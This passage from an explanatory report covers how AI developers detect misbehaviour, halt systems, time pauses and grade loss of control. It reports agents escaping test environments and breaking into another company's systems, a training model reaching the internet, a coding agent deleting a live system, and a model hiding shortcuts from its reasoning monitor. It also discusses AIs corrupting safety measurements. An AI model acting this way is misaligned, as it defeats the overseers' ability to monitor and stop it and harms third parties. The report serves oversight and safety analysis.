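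The calculation also treats all present misbehaviour as able to reproduce itself, which EleutherAI calls a crude way to allow for more of it being able to do so in future. It holds the rates constant and assumes that developers never mistake cooperative work for uncooperative work. It leaves out policy changes, though a large rise in observed misbehaviour would probably prompt one. EleutherAI considers the model unreliable once the uncooperative share is large, so the figures of 25 per cent and above are the least reliable.

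The author sees more promise in using the model to decide what researchers should measure. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different plausible parameters, and 35 per cent of the runs ended well. That share was 60 per cent among runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour. But for every run that ended well, there was one that ended badly in which the rate of observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. A low rate therefore could never guarantee safety, although a rise could justify an alarm.

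Developers could learn more by retesting old models with new tools. The model predicts that better tools will find misbehaviour that earlier ones missed, and Anthropic's published scores for the same models did tend to get worse as its tests improved. If new tools eventually stopped finding more, developers would have a good estimate of how much the old models had misbehaved and how much the original tests had missed. For this reason, EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends keeping old models, their tests, and records of the conditions in which developers used the models. But these estimates would arrive late, and they would be less useful the faster new models replace old ones.

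## Stopping an AI system or slowing its development in time

Finding misbehaviour in an AI system helps only if people can stop the system before it does serious harm. To stop it, someone has to notice the behaviour, judge whether it is a real problem, decide what to do and give the order, and the order has to take effect. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published times for most of these five steps. It paused some of its work several times in 2026 after its models did things nobody had authorised.

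### How long a stop takes

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure the company adopted that summer. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of this system detecting suspicious activity. If the alert points to a breach of a critical security boundary, the staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

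In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central halt system. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to the company's *Control Room*. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job has its own number, and the software running the model checks that this number still has permission whenever the job needs output. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system withdraws the permission. The job may continue for up to 35 seconds because the software reuses recent check results to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access.

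If the staff use all the time allowed, the procedure takes just over an hour. The halt takes 35 seconds, about 1 per cent of that. OpenAI wants to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but this would hardly shorten the total, which also doesn't include any time before the monitoring system detects the activity.

In September, before Control Room existed, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in its restrictions. The incident shows where delays can occur before a shutdown. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the times of the alert and the review, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* gives the time of the shutdown.

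| Part of the stop | September 2026 | Present procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | alert within 15 minutes | alert within 30 minutes of detection |
| Judge | review began 3 minutes later | up to 30 minutes |
| Decide and give the order | about 2.5 hours | pause if still in doubt |
| Take effect | included above | at most 35 seconds |

The September delay was partly technical, because the run should have stopped automatically and didn't. But a person could still shut it down by hand, and OpenAI admitted to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Knight Capital's staff had similarly spent 45 minutes looking for the fault while their system kept trading. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a sensible response because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure.

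The rule will also stop some harmless work, and nobody outside the company knows how much. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop.

An hour can be fast enough to stop an AI system. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into another company's systems. When OpenAI later replayed the records through its new monitoring system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, so even a response as slow as September's would have prevented the break-in. But if agents did the same things ten times as fast, the break-in would follow about three hours after the escape, and a response like September's would come only minutes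 before it. The replay is also a favourable test, because OpenAI built the new system knowing what had happened in July.

Noticing a loss of control may take much longer once a model is in ordinary use. *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on interviews with 14 experts, found that people check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually give it decisions they never meant to hand over. Outside observers can find some signs of this in public records and in conversations that users share, but they can't detect a loss of control in real time or with much confidence, because the companies hold the most informative records.

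### From a training run to a whole industry

A training run is the easiest thing to stop, because the developer owns or rents the computers and no customer depends on the run. But stopping it doesn't undo what agents have already done elsewhere. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that a review of past activity led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

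Stopping a deployed model is also technically simple if the developer runs it on central servers. According to Raj, OpenAI already had systems for taking down the models it serves to customers. But customers may have built their work around the model, so a halt does more damage the longer they have relied on it. A trial with few users avoids most of this damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI added new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

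A deployed system can also cause damage before anyone thinks of stopping it. *Signals in the Noise* describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025. The agent selected deleting and rebuilding the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

An AI system is much harder to stop once its weights are published. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own machines, where no central service can refuse permission. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek news report from July 2025, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was postponing an open model for more safety tests because nobody can recall weights once they are out. Deleting every copy is physically possible, but the developer has no power to do it. The intervention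 window therefore closes at publication, and people have to notice a problem, judge it and decide what to do before then.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a company process that requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These are good times for a review because each step makes the model harder to withdraw.

A whole industry is even harder to stop, because nobody can give the order. One company can halt its own work, but its rivals continue. Engineers' methods for analysing control don't yet help much with this problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adapts one such method to AI and lists faulty sensors, faulty actuators and delays among the causes of losing control. It leaves self-improving AI systems and systems with no single controller for later work, and a competitive AI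 industry may soon have both features.

### OpenAI's pauses

After the July incident, OpenAI cut off its most advanced models from research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each job before letting it resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

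OpenAI paused training again after the September incident. The Tribune reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause would have started on 20 September. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt training to 25 September, so the company may have started with a partial pause and then widened it.

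OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown faults in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what they found before ending the pause. It reported no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Without the pause, its models would have kept training in an environment with these faults.

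The pauses were expensive. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from securing its research environments but gives no total. Monitoring also requires computing power after a pause ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that it takes about 20 additional units of computing for every 100 units monitored.

### What triggers action

In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet this threshold. Anthropic based its statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

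Including expectations is a good way to deal with delay, because a company that waits for proof learns about the acceleration only after it has happened. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it tightened its monitoring of a model called Astra on preliminary evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking.

Even so, Anthropic's judgement may have come late. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, more than three months passed before the filing, which is long enough for the time horizons METR measures to nearly double.

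Meeting a threshold doesn't stop anything by itself. Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. After the November statement, people still have to decide whether those safeguards are strong enough for the faster progress Anthropic now expects, and then act on that decision.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. Under such a rule, developers would pause the run until someone had finished judging the evidence, so a slow judgement would not leave the system running. The company admits that its safety arguments are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, so a run could still pass on weak evidence.

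The law mostly applies after an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) states that from January 2027, large developers in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that California already requires reports within 15 days. The next table compares these and other delays with the growth in METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months.

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizons |
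|---|---|---|
| Control Room's halt | 35 seconds | almost none |
| New York's deadline | 72 hours | 2% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 7% |
| California's deadline | 15 days | 10% |
| OpenAI's slowest disclosure in September | about 11 months | 8-fold |
| A law that takes a year to pass | 12 months | 10-fold |

Time horizons measure what AI systems can do, not how dangerous they are, but they give a rough idea of how outdated a decision may be by the time it takes effect. Both reporting deadlines are short by this standard. The deadlines matter less than how soon a developer discovers a problem and whether it counts as an incident.

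The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials knew about one episode in the spring but chose not to disclose it. The company later said it was not a security incident. In September it published six reports on misbehaviour by its models, with the earliest case dating from the previous October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late. Even when a company reports an incident promptly, the authorities still have to judge it and decide what to do.

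### Severity scales and warning zones

People can decide faster if they have agreed beforehand how serious different events are. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) grades a loss of control by its severity and duration. In a deviation, the mildest grade, a system departs from what people want but does limited harm. In a bounded loss of control, the harm is serious but people can still contain it. A strict loss of control is permanent. The point of no return, where the recoverable region ends, lies between the bounded and strict grades. An event can pass that point while its harm still looks moderate, so officials who judge only by present damage may grade it too low.

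The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It names seven kinds of behaviour to look for:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradually drifting away from intended behaviour

The warning level depends on where, how often and how seriously these behaviours appear.

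| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours |
| 1 | Seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several behaviours at once, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, large-scale harm |

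The scale gives engineers and officials a common vocabulary, but its warnings come late. Harm is already measurable at level 4, and corrections no longer work at level 5. An official who needs a year to respond would have to begin at level 2 or 3, when the evidence is still sparse.

The scale also places research at the safe end, which is no longer accurate. OpenAI's July incident belongs at level 1 because it began in an internal test, yet the agents broke into systems that another company was using.

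EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour suggests three zones. In the green zone, the risk of a takeover is low, the measurements work and there is room for error. In the orange zone, the risk is still low and the measurements still work, but developers have to act to get back to green. In the red zone, the risk is too high or the measurements are failing. The scheme is meant to give a warning only on the way from green to red. Once a system is in the red zone, a reassuring measurement is not evidence of safety, because the AI systems being measured may be capable enough to corrupt it.

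Whether the warning comes in time depends on the width of the orange zone. If the uncooperative share of AI labour drifts upwards at speed *v*, and measuring and responding together take a time *d*, the zone must be wider than

*vd*

Suppose the orange zone runs from a share of 5 to 10 per cent, and the share rises by one percentage point a month. If tests are two months out of date and fixes take another two months, the share reaches 9 per cent before it starts to fall. If AI development speeds up and the share rises twice as fast, it reaches 13 per cent, which is in the red zone, before the fixes work. Developers would then have to halve the four-month delay or start acting at a much lower share.

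Developers also need separate evidence that they are starting in the green zone. AI systems that behaved well while waiting for a chance to do harm undetected would be especially hard to measure. The model's author replies that as long as cooperative systems do nearly all the work, they will probably discover such tactics first, but doesn't claim to have proved this.

### When training spoils the warning

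A developer can damage a warning system by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

After the error, far fewer shortcuts were mentioned in the model's reasoning, but the count had also become less reliable. For every 100 shortcuts mentioned, the model took about 113 in total before the error and about 157 afterwards. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a large improvement and had no sign that more were being left out. Google discovered the change because it could also check what the model did.

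Google gives this as a reason not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning too, but they also examine the model's internal activity and actions. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. The error is a good reason to combine several kinds of evidence and check regularly that they still agree.

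### Whether to slow down early

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development and give people more time to manage its risks. Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continuing to move quickly, and President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China.

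The main argument for slowing AI development is that responses take time. A company can make its halt system faster, but people still need time to judge evidence, and legislators need time to agree. At the current pace, time horizons grow by about 78 per cent during a three-month response. At half that pace, they would grow by 33 per cent. A slowdown limits growth during every later response, while a three-month pause provides three extra months only once.

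Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, thinks the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. This argument justifies spending a lot on monitoring, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would reduce the danger.

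A slowdown is easier to reverse than a permanent loss of control, so it has some option value. But that value is small unless people use the time to learn something or make repairs, as OpenAI did in September. A company that slows down could also lose its lead for good.

One objection to slowing AI is that it would also slow the defences. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing what to pause. For example, when OpenAI moved its paused jobs to safer environments, it moved safety and alignment research first.

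In August, Anthropic argued that existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary, citing a 186-page risk report. This was probably the report that METR later criticised for understating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The criticism weakens Anthropic's case, though safeguards can be adequate even if progress is faster than reported.

Competition is the most practical objection to a pause. If the leading company is two months ahead and stops alone for six, its rivals catch up after two, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by two months at most. Only the company that pauses is set back, and a less careful rival may take the lead. Short pauses like OpenAI's mostly avoid these problems but gain little time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development, while neither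 OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Rivals would therefore have to agree on limits and be able to check that others kept to them. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and for compatible standards in other countries. Under a more specific plan from the company, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

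OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A shared score would make companies easier to compare, but better tools or further training can make a model more dangerous without improving its text prediction. The plan also leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check. Governments have barely begun to agree on such questions. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but Trump then ruled out slowing down.
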